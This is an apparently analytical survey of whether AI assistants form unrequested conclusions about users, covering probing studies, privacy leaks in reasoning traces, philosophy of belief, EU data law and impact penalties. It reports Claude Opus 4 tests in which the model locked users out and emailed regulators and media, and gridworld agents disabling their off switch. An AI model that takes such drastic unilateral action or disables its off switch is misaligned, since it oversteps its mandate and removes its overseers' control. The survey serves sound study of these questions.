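The control probes predicted all four attributes less accurately than the simple classifier, which used only the conversations' wording. The wording was so informative because the conversations were artificial. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and Llama-2-Chat had written them while playing users with a given attribute, and had filled them with clues. When Garg trained the simple classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned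 the style of the model that wrote the text. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot establish whether the chatbot forms a picture of its user. A better test would need conversations whose wording reveals the attribute less directly.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users mentioned a demographic fact at the start of a conversation, and the researchers checked whether models still retained it several turns later. Probes on a Llama model recovered every attribute with more than 90% accuracy throughout. On OLMo, a fully open model, accuracy for age had dropped to 67% by the end. The researchers also measured surprisal, which is how improbable a piece of text is under the model. By the end of the conversation, the user's true socioeconomic group was the least surprising option at least 99% of the time for every model, but for gender the figure fell as low as 69% in Google's Gemma.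 These results are evidence of memory rather than inference, although an agent that remembers a stated fact can later combine it with other clues.

Newer methods train a second model to read the activations of the first. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to report what an assistant believes about its user. They were concerned, among other things, that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders recovered the assistant's beliefs more accurately than direct questions did. They also predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its activations. This second result is harder to attribute to the wording of the conversation, because the edits did not change the text.

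A probe for pregnancy can find only pregnancy, which is a drawback when the aim is to discover conclusions that nobody anticipated. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that does not need a list of things to look for. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a written description. The second reads only the description and produces a reconstruction ĥ. The researchers train the pair to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

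error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so training favours informative descriptions. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions included user traits that the context implied, such as gender and occupation. To check that descriptions correspond to something the model uses, the researchers took one that suggested the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. At a high enough strength, the steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

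The method's descriptions can also contain false details, which is a serious weakness. If a text refers to a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The copy that writes the descriptions may also infer a user's occupation itself, as any strong reader of activations might. The rhyme experiment reduces this worry for rhymes, but each conclusion about a user would need a similar check.

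Together, these studies make it likely that models form some views of their users without being asked. They do not show how often this happens. The results also fit an older finding called overlearning, in which a network trained for one purpose learns to recognize attributes that the purpose does not require.

### Facts pieced together from training data

A model can also form a conclusion from clues in its training data before anyone gives it a task. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts from training that the prompt neither contains nor directly refers to. For *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on documents about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When a later prompt addressed a model as Pangolin, the model could respond in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

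In a harder version, the prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant". One set of training documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and another described how Pangolin answers, so the model had to connect the two. Scores were low, but with one prompt, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered in German on most of the test inputs, which they could hardly have done without combining the documents.

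Models also learned which sources were reliable. Berglund and colleagues invented two news outlets that made conflicting claims about the chatbots, and included examples of the chatbots' behaviour that agreed with one outlet more often than the other. No document described either outlet as reliable. When one outlet was always right, the trained model followed it in 98% of tests on new chatbots. When it was right three quarters of the time, the model followed it in 92%, and with two equally reliable outlets, the figure was 60%.

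In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that had been left out of their training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. When asked afterwards, the model could identify the hidden city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no single document gave enough information to work this out. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

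This is evidence that a model can form a conclusion unasked, since nobody asked it to name the city during training. However, the model stated the conclusion only when asked. Training also encouraged the model to form it, because inferring that the city is Paris helps predict the distances more accurately. Inferring that Anna is pregnant might similarly help a model predict the next line of her emails, even if her pregnancy is irrelevant to the booking.

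*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models that could easily combine two facts in a prompt had difficulty combining facts they had met only in training, even when researchers put the related facts next to each other in the training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines inference from a behaviour to its explanation. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots and then showed it sample replies, from which it could name at least one of the chatbots. The paper also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained only on examples of a behaviour can describe that behaviour when asked. Such a description is an inference the model makes about itself, as is a suspicion that it is being tested.

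All these experiments used models that are several generations old, so the failures in particular may be out of date. In practice, an assistant can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the inbox. If Anna's employer had trained the assistant on company emails, it might have the clues about her before it opened a message.

### Private information in reasoning traces

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what models write while reasoning about a person's private data. It tested 13 models, ranging from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, as personal assistants. In the main test, each prompt contained an invented user's profile of 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions. It also described a situation, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked for one of the fields. The model had to decide whether sharing that field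 was appropriate. Combining 20 profiles, 8 situations and 26 fields made 4,160 prompts. The models were also instructed to use placeholders in their reasoning, such as a marker in place of the user's actual age.

The eight reasoning models in the researchers' table, which write a trace before they answer, largely did not follow the instruction. Private data appeared in 19% of s1's traces, 78% of s1.1's, 49% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the eight, and slightly over half of those from each of the other five. Placeholders appeared in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and in roughly 1% or fewer of the other models' traces. Both s1 and s1.1 have 32 billion parameters and share a base model, so size does not explain the difference between them.

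Few of these leaks involved an inference. Green and colleagues read 100 traces with leaks and sorted the leaks by type. In about 75% of cases the model repeated one attribute from the profile, in 17% it repeated several, and in 7% it referred to the user by name. The model had also been asked about the field it leaked. When asked whether to reveal the age of a 34-year-old user, a model tends to begin by writing that the user is 34. Green and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant.

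The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these models wrote private information in their traces despite instructions not to, but it provides almost no evidence that they inferred anything new. A model that had inferred Anna's pregnancy might write it down just as freely, but the experiment didn't test this.

Longer reasoning put private data in more of the traces but made inappropriate disclosures in the answers less common. The researchers made three of the models keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with phrases such as "But, wait". As the traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share that contained private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the share of answers with an inappropriate disclosure fell by about 10 points. The models apparently reconsidered and became more cautious, which also led them to withhold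 some information they should have shared.

The contents of a trace can also leak. On average, 5.6% of answers contained reasoning that should have stayed in the trace, and for s1 it was 26%. An attacker could also ask a model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this exposed at least one private field that an attempt to extract the original instructions had not. Green and colleagues replaced private data in the traces with placeholders before the models answered. The share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 3 points on average, but the models shared 8 points less of the information that the task required.

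Leaks in the answers had other causes. In 40% of the leaks the researchers examined, the model misjudged what the situation required. In 16%, it treated a field such as hobbies as less sensitive than others and so acceptable to share, and in 11% it treated whoever was asking as trustworthy.

In Huang and colleagues' *InferPriv* test, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive attribute when told not to overshare. The test examined only replies, so it doesn't show whether newer models still write private information in their reasoning traces.

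### Acting on a conclusion

An agent does not have to write a conclusion down for it to have an effect. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen in an agent that serves the same person over time. The agent keeps a hidden user model, S. When a request q arrives, it selects or computes the part of S that seems relevant, C. Its visible behaviour o, which may be an answer or an action such as a booking, then follows a probability distribution that depends on both the request and the selected information:

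p(o | q, C)

An outsider sees only q and o, but can learn something about C from how the agent chooses. C can include conclusions that no record states. For the dinner, it might contain "Anna is probably pregnant" even though the stored emails mention only wine, cheese and a scan.

In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, recommendations varied with users' wealth, although no user had asked for that. This is evidence that agents use information about people without being asked, but they don't always have to infer that information.

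Anthropic found a clearer case of inference while testing Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Early versions sometimes answered prompts entirely in English in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to describe the model's activations. The descriptions suggested that subtle, misleading cues had led the model to fixate on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker.

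One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but that doesn't seem to explain why the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations the researchers examined, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it.

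The researchers then found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. On such data, a model that guesses the writer's first language can predict the response better, so training probably rewarded the inference even though no user wanted it. This case covers two of the stages, since the model apparently formed a conclusion about the user and then acted on it. However, it comes from a fault in early versions of one model and doesn't show how often released models do something similar.

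A more drastic response to an unrequested conclusion is to report the user to the authorities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which covers tests run before the model's release in May 2025, describes scenarios in which the model encountered egregious wrongdoing by the people it was working for. When it had command-line access and instructions to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and law enforcement. In one example, it wrote to American regulators about plans to falsify clinical trial data.

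Nobody had asked the model to report anything, but an instruction to act boldly makes reporting much more likely. The scenarios also made the wrongdoing hard to miss, so they tested what the model would do with a conclusion more than whether it would reach one. An assistant that suspects fraud from a few odd invoices while reconciling accounts has a harder inference to make, and could much more easily be wrong about a colleague.

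## When is an unrequested conclusion a harm, and when is it a service?

Suppose the assistant works out that Anna is pregnant, books the table it would have booked anyway and never mentions the pregnancy to anyone. It is hard to say what Anna has lost, but some philosophers think a belief can wrong the person it concerns even if nobody acts on it. Others think only actions and disclosures can.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

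Basu and Schroeder (2018) defend the first view in *Doxastic Wronging*. A doxastic wrong is one that a person commits against someone just by believing something about them. In their main example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where another guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. He understands why she thinks so, but it still hurts. If she apologised for letting the belief show, or for not checking first, she would seem insincere if she still believed it. Basu and Schroeder conclude that the wrong lies in the belief itself.

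Basu and Schroeder consider two objections. The first is that people cannot choose their beliefs, so they cannot wrong anyone by holding them. The second is that a belief with good evidence behind it seems to need no apology. They answer both by arguing that the standards of evidence depend partly on morality. On this view, known as moral encroachment, a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake morally, so the wife's belief is unjustified as well as wrong. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, Basu (2018) argues that we should take doxastic wrongs seriously even when the believer seems rational, since an unjust world may supply evidence for many objectionable beliefs.

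Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, extend the idea to machines. They treat an AI system as having a belief, or something like one, if it is disposed to reason and act as though a statement were true. Their example is COMPAS, American software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. It scored Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, at 8 and Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies, at 3. One of them finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden. The other does not share that intuition for a case where nobody acted on the score or disclosed it. Ma and Valton think most arguments for doxastic wrongs rest on intuitions like these, which differ from person to person.

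Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, see the appeal of the examples but reject the conclusion. One of their arguments concerns degrees of belief. Suppose the wife never quite believes that her husband has been drinking, but her confidence rises from 10% to 80%. He would resent this almost as much as outright belief. Moral encroachment doesn't explain his resentment, because it raises the evidence needed only for outright belief. It gives her no reason to leave a probability unchanged when she has relevant evidence. This objection is especially relevant to AI because the dinner assistant's conclusion is also a probability, which rose from 10% to 90% as it read the inbox. If the probability should have stayed at 10%, then the assistant should have ignored the emails.

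Enoch and Spectre attribute the wrong to things connected with the belief, such as a racist attitude, a careless investigation or something the believer later does. They accept that a belief can harm someone without wronging them. For example, people can be deeply hurt that someone doesn't find them attractive, even though that person has done nothing wrong.

A similar dispute concerns the right to privacy. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating that right. If Smith mentions being on dialysis to Tom, a doctor, Tom may infer that Smith's kidneys don't work, even if Smith would rather he didn't know. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson earlier argued that nobody violates a person's privacy by "simply knowing something about him".

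Mainz's main opponents, Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, imagine an actress, Annabel, who keeps a rare genetic disorder private. She posts her DNA online to promote research, unaware that it reveals the disorder. A researcher deduces it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her privacy, because she never intended to make the disorder public. They accept that, on their view, Sherlock Holmes would also infringe her privacy merely by deducing the disorder from her stories at a party, if he knew that she was trying to hide it.

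Mainz thinks this asks too much of people. Suppose Tim knows that owning a certain type of pickup truck predicts voting Republican, and he couldn't stop himself from inferring how his neighbour Jones votes. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would have some obligation to put his fingers in his ears when Jones started talking about his truck. This objection is good in Tim's case but weaker for software, because developers can choose which messages an assistant opens and what they train it to notice. Those choices burden them much less than a lifetime of guarding against such inferences would burden Tim.

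Mainz's principle is also limited to information that was legitimate to obtain. The user received Anna's emails legitimately, but it is debatable whether the assistant should have opened all three threads to book a table. If it should not have, the principle does not settle whether the inference was a further violation.

In Anna's case, the sceptics have the better argument if the software never voices or uses its conclusion. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, grounds doxastic wronging in the role that beliefs play in relationships between people. A wife's suspicion changes her marriage, but Anna has no comparable relationship with her friend's booking software. Basu's argument is harder to dismiss when a system applies a degrading stereotype to a whole group, though even then the careless training or the later decision would explain much of the wrong.

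### The conclusion as a standing risk

A middle position is that forming the conclusion does not itself wrong Anna but puts her at risk of being wronged. If a neighbour copied someone's house key and put the copy in a drawer, nothing would be missing from the house, but the owner would have reason to object. Mainz notes that some philosophers justify privacy rights in a similar way, by appealing to people's interest in preventing the misuse of their personal information.

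On this view, an unrequested conclusion should be judged by the probability that it gets out, multiplied by the harm if it does. The probability depends heavily on how long the assistant keeps the conclusion. Suppose a stored conclusion has a 1% chance each month of reaching someone it shouldn't. If the assistant deletes it after the booking, the risk is negligible. If the assistant keeps it for three years, the risk is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. The assistant could leak the conclusion without any attacker being involved. A month after the dinner, the user might ask for birthday present ideas for Anna, and the assistant might suggest a baby monitor.

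But the emails are a standing risk as well. If the assistant deletes its conclusion but can still search the inbox, it can work out the pregnancy again in seconds. Forming the conclusion adds much less risk than having access to the emails, unless the assistant saves the conclusion somewhere that outlasts the emails or that other people can read. So this argument is a stronger case for short retention and narrow access than for stopping the assistant from drawing the conclusion.

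### How users react to conclusions about themselves

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate conclusions drawn from their own conversations. The researchers built a tool that extracts the facts a person stated in their exported ChatGPT history and uses a language model to infer more. For example, if a user drafts a sick note offering to finish some work that evening, the tool might infer that she feels under pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about a dozen inferences, for a total of 215. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the tool then selected the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each of six categories.

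Participants' average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and afterwards they rated their interest at 4.3 and how upset they felt at 1.7. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. The 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. Monteiro and colleagues call the first group the "creepy corner". When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the system to reach it from her earlier conversations.

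Some discomfort came from mistakes. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool had given one person the wrong name and had treated another's single request as a habit. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember family matters.

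Comfort also depended on who would use an inference and what it was about, as these average ratings out of 5 show.

| Inferences | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target adverts | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

The questions paired each recipient with only one purpose, so the ratings cannot show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. About half of the participants also found the idea of outside tools acting for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

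With only 18 participants, even a random sample of users in which 14 felt discomfort would be compatible with a true share between about 55% and 91%. This sample was not random. All the participants were in the United States, most used language models every day, and they were unusually familiar with AI. People who dislike being profiled may also have been less willing to upload their chat histories. Each participant rated about a dozen inferences, so the 215 ratings are not independent. Monteiro and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and point out that their tool shows what a system could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT does infer.

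A bigger limitation for the dinner example is that participants judged inferences about themselves. They had chosen to use ChatGPT, and some said they had accepted a loss of privacy in return for its help. Anna had agreed to no such exchange with her friend's assistant. The study offers little guidance on what she would find acceptable, except that she would probably mind an inference more if it surprised her or reached people she didn't want to have it.

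### Conclusions people would want an agent to draw

Doctors often find things they were not looking for, which they call incidental findings. A scan for kidney stones may show a growth on the lung, and a genetic test for one disease may reveal a high risk of another. Professional medical bodies have spent years working out what to do with them. In 2013 a US presidential commission on bioethics advised clinicians to anticipate such findings and to discuss with patients, before the test, how they would handle them.

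The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics went further that year, recommending that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for any reason also check 56 genes linked to serious conditions that doctors can do something about, and report what they found whatever the patient preferred. After criticism, it changed the policy in 2014 so that patients could opt out. The list has since grown to more than 80 genes. It leaves out the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited condition that doctors cannot prevent.

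The opt-out reflects a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to information about their health but requires doctors to respect the wishes of those who don't want it. A person might reasonably prefer not to learn of a risk they can do nothing about. The right has limits, partly because a genetic result can also matter to relatives, who may want to know.

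Medical practice suggests some tests for an agent's conclusions: how serious the matter is, how reliable the finding is, whether anyone can act on it, and whether the person it concerns wants to hear it. Anna's pregnancy is serious, but she already knows about it, and the assistant would be telling someone else. A doctor who finds something unexpected normally tells the patient, but an agent usually reports to its user, who may have no right to the information.

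A coding agent is often in a simpler position. Suppose a developer asks one to change the date format on a website, and it notices that the login page inserts whatever visitors type directly into a database command. An attacker could use this flaw to read every customer's record. The task didn't require the agent to notice, but almost any developer would want to be told. A private note to the developer is helpful, but rewriting the login page without permission is a side effect of the older kind and might break something. Describing the flaw in a public bug tracker could alert attackers before anyone fixes it.

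In other cases, safety depends on an inference the user did not request and may not want. Someone tells an assistant that he has found a new home for his dog and paid off his debts, and later asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Each message is ordinary, but together they suggest that he may be planning to kill himself. Someone who wants to make a poison might likewise spread the work over several innocent-looking chemistry questions. An assistant that took every message at face value would answer both of them. To avoid this, it has to combine clues from separate messages, as the dinner assistant did with Anna's three threads.

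Philosophers have written about conclusions that an agent ought to draw. Ma and Valton include among their topics "morally owed beliefs", which an AI system ought to hold. Mainz gives a human example: a doctor who has a duty to treat a patient also has a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with them.

A blanket penalty on unrequested conclusions would discourage all of these inferences. It might even discourage the valuable ones most. Suppose that the designers charge the assistant for each bit by which its beliefs move away from those of an agent that knows only what the task needs. In the earlier example, the move from 10% to 90% on Anna's pregnancy came to 2.54 bits. Now suppose that 1% of people who ask about painkillers are in danger, and that the clues raise the assistant's estimate for this user to 60%. The divergence is

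0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.99) ≈ 3.02 bits

The penalty is larger even though the assistant is less sure, because danger is rare and rare events are more surprising. Designers could exempt conclusions about danger, but the assistant often cannot tell that a conversation is exempt until it has drawn the conclusion. So the exemption would also have to cover looking for danger, and an assistant that looks for signs of suicide or fraud will learn other things about people's lives.

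An assistant that is free to look for danger will also raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations involve real danger, and that an assistant recognises 90% of these while wrongly suspecting 1% of the others. It will raise about 109 suspicions, of which 9 are correct. The 100 mistakes do little damage if the assistant responds by asking how the user is and mentioning a helpline, but they could do a great deal if it calls the police. It is therefore much easier to justify drawing such conclusions than acting on them drastically, as Claude Opus 4 did when it contacted regulators in tests.

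### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of inference since 2 February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The second covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as faces, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The second ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work.

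Neither ban would protect Anna, because pregnancy is on neither list. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. Both bans target systems supplied or used for a forbidden kind of inference. They apply less clearly to a general assistant that reaches the same conclusion while doing something else.

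The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, goes further. It prohibits processing sensitive data, including data about health and sexual orientation, unless one of several exceptions applies. In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, to be published online. The court ruled in 2022 that such a name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation and so counts as sensitive data. A year later, in a case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. For side effects, this means a company cannot excuse an inference by showing that nobody wanted it.

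In 2024 the court also treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, although customers may be buying for someone else. By similar reasoning, Anna's three emails might count as health data. Such a broad reading is hard to apply, because many ordinary messages hint at someone's health and a company cannot realistically treat them all as medical records. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which probably include a private person's dinner plans, but the exemption does not automatically cover the company that runs the assistant.

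These rulings interpret a law that the EU is now revising. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow AI models to be trained on sensitive data, with new safeguards. Privacy campaigners object in noyb's *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which should happen in February 2027.

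In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more direct approach, a "right to reasonable inferences". They argued that data protection law gives people considerable control over the data used in an analysis but little over the conclusions drawn from it. The right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that are hard to verify and either invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and that the method is reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

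EU law still contains no general right of this kind. The relevance test in such a right would give sensible answers in many of the cases above, since a pregnancy is irrelevant to a booking for six, while a security flaw is relevant to almost any work on a website. But a company can justify an inference in advance only if it knows its system will draw that inference. This is feasible for a credit-scoring model, which produces the same type of conclusion every time, whereas nobody can list everything an assistant might notice in an inbox.

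In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) argues that US privacy laws and proposals still concentrate on identifiable records and neglect a model's ability to infer. California's consumer privacy law is a partial exception, because it treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. Ogbogu wants companies that deploy large models to audit which sensitive traits their systems can infer from ordinary conversations. Such audits would not show what a model infers without being asked.

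## Can impact penalties be extended from objects to beliefs?

Impact penalties let designers limit the damage an agent does without listing every object it might break. A similar penalty on conclusions might limit what an agent infers without a list of every inference it shouldn't draw. Researchers developed the best-known impact penalties for agents in small simulated worlds, but one of them can already penalize an agent for learning something.

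### Reachable states and attainable goals

One simple penalty depends on how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act. A robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much the agent has reduced its access to all possible states:

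d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline. The term reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any plan achieves, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is 1 or slightly less. When γ is 1, reach(s, x) is the probability of ever getting to x under the best plan.

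Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each either intact or broken. The room has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes 20 states unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 20/40, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves 10 reachable states and raises the penalty to 0.75.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because many states become unreachable once someone has eaten it. The best baseline was stepwise, comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, did not put a rescued vase back on a belt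 to break, and did not push a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states, and they acknowledge that it is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Besides the real task, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these, but it pays for any change in how well it could:

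penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The full reward is the task reward minus λ · penalty / scale. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing), so the result doesn't depend on the units the designer uses to score the goals.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated new ones for each trial, and as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects nobody had described to it. They attribute this to goals being correlated. Damaging a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to do almost anything one might want to do there.

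Relative reachability normally penalizes an agent only for losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes it for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that escapes being switched off can achieve more than one that doesn't, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to escape. Krakovna and colleagues found this in an experiment with an off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone.

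### When learning makes an agent more able

Penalizing an agent for gains in ability can mean penalizing it for gaining knowledge. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to open a safe, which is worth 1 point, and the agent has a single attempt. It knows that the code is one of ten, so it can expect 0.1 points. An email contains the code, so after reading it the agent can expect 1 point. If the email is about to disappear, the penalty for reading it is therefore about 0.9 before scaling, although nothing in the room has moved. This happens only under partial observation, where the agent can't see everything that matters. Relative reachability in its usual form would not penalize reading the email, because it does not count gains.

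The penalty for reading the email is almost zero if the email stays where it is. Qᵢ measures the reward the agent would get if it pursued goal i as well as it could from the next step onwards. An agent that wanted to open the safe would start by reading the email, so doing nothing now would delay it by only one step. Turner and colleagues' default setting multiplies a reward by 0.996 for each step of delay. Reading now is worth 0.996 and reading one step later is worth 0.992, so the penalty is 0.004.

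Turner and colleagues found the same weakness with their off switch. If an agent could still disable the switch one step later, the penalty for disabling it immediately was only 1 point. At the default setting, the difference between staying on indefinitely and being off would have been 250 points. They solved this by simulating enough steps of inaction before the comparison that the agent could no longer disable the switch. This would not help with an inbox, which the agent can usually still open later. The method would penalize an agent for gaining access to the inbox, which makes conclusions available, but hardly at all for reading the inbox and drawing those conclusions.

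It also leaves out knowledge that is irrelevant to the auxiliary goals. In the comments on the forum post *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader brings up a taxi driver who learns a customer's destination. Turner replies that the driver has learned something, but that this has no impact in the intended sense, because it doesn't change how well the driver can get what they want. Knowing about Anna's pregnancy would be equally irrelevant to an assistant whose auxiliary goals were stacking pallets and cleaning floors.

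A penalty could instead measure changes in belief directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes closest to this. Nayebi's assistant has five aims in strict order of priority: to defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and, last, do its task. Since the assistant can't observe the whole state of the world, Nayebi computes its impact from its beliefs:

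penalty = average over i of |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Each uᵢ gives a feature of the world, such as whether the off switch works, a score between 0 and 1. E_b[uᵢ] is the score the assistant expects given its belief b before acting, and E_b′[uᵢ] is the score it expects given its updated belief b′.

Nayebi's formula is meant to protect the off switch, but it works for any feature. If u is 1 when Anna is pregnant and 0 when she isn't, the expected value of u is the assistant's probability that she is pregnant. If that probability rose from 10% to 90%, the penalty would be 0.8.

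However, Nayebi's single-step penalty would not apply to reading her emails. The updated belief reflects the assistant's action and the human's reply, but not anything new the assistant reads. And before opening an inbox, an assistant with consistent probabilities must expect its belief to stay the same on average. Suppose one inbox in ten would raise its probability to 90% and the other nine would lower it to about 1%. The average is still 10%, so the penalty is zero. To penalize reading, a designer could average the size of the change over the possible inboxes, which here gives 0.16. Even then, Nayebi's ordering would be too strict for a dinner booking. Low impact outranks the task, so the assistant would give up the booking rather than read an informative email.

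### What people believe after a robot has acted

Klassen and colleagues look at other people's beliefs rather than the agent's own. They describe three types of epistemic side effect:

- **False beliefs.** A robot can say something untrue, act in a way that observers misinterpret, or secretly change the world so that a true belief becomes outdated.
- **Ignorance.** It can move things without anyone knowing where they went.
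- **True beliefs.** It can reveal something that people are better off not knowing, such as plans for a surprise party.

Their method discourages some of these effects without representing anyone's beliefs. A robot acts first and a human acts afterwards. The robot sees everything, while the human sees only part of the situation. On its last step, the robot receives an added reward that depends on how well the human is likely to do:

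final reward = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward for that step, s is the state it leaves behind, and h is everything the human has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from then on. The robot is unsure what the human wants, so it takes the average, E, over the possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own reward and the human's expected reward count, and γ discounts later rewards. On all earlier steps, the robot receives only α₁ · r.

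The value depends on both h and s because people act on what they have seen, but the results depend on how things really are. Someone who didn't see a robot move the plates will go to the old cupboard and find it empty.

Klassen and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The human can't see what the robot does or look inside closed cupboards. The robot and the human each lose 1 point for every action they take. The researchers set α₁ and γ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, so the robot counts a point lost by the human as about four of its own.

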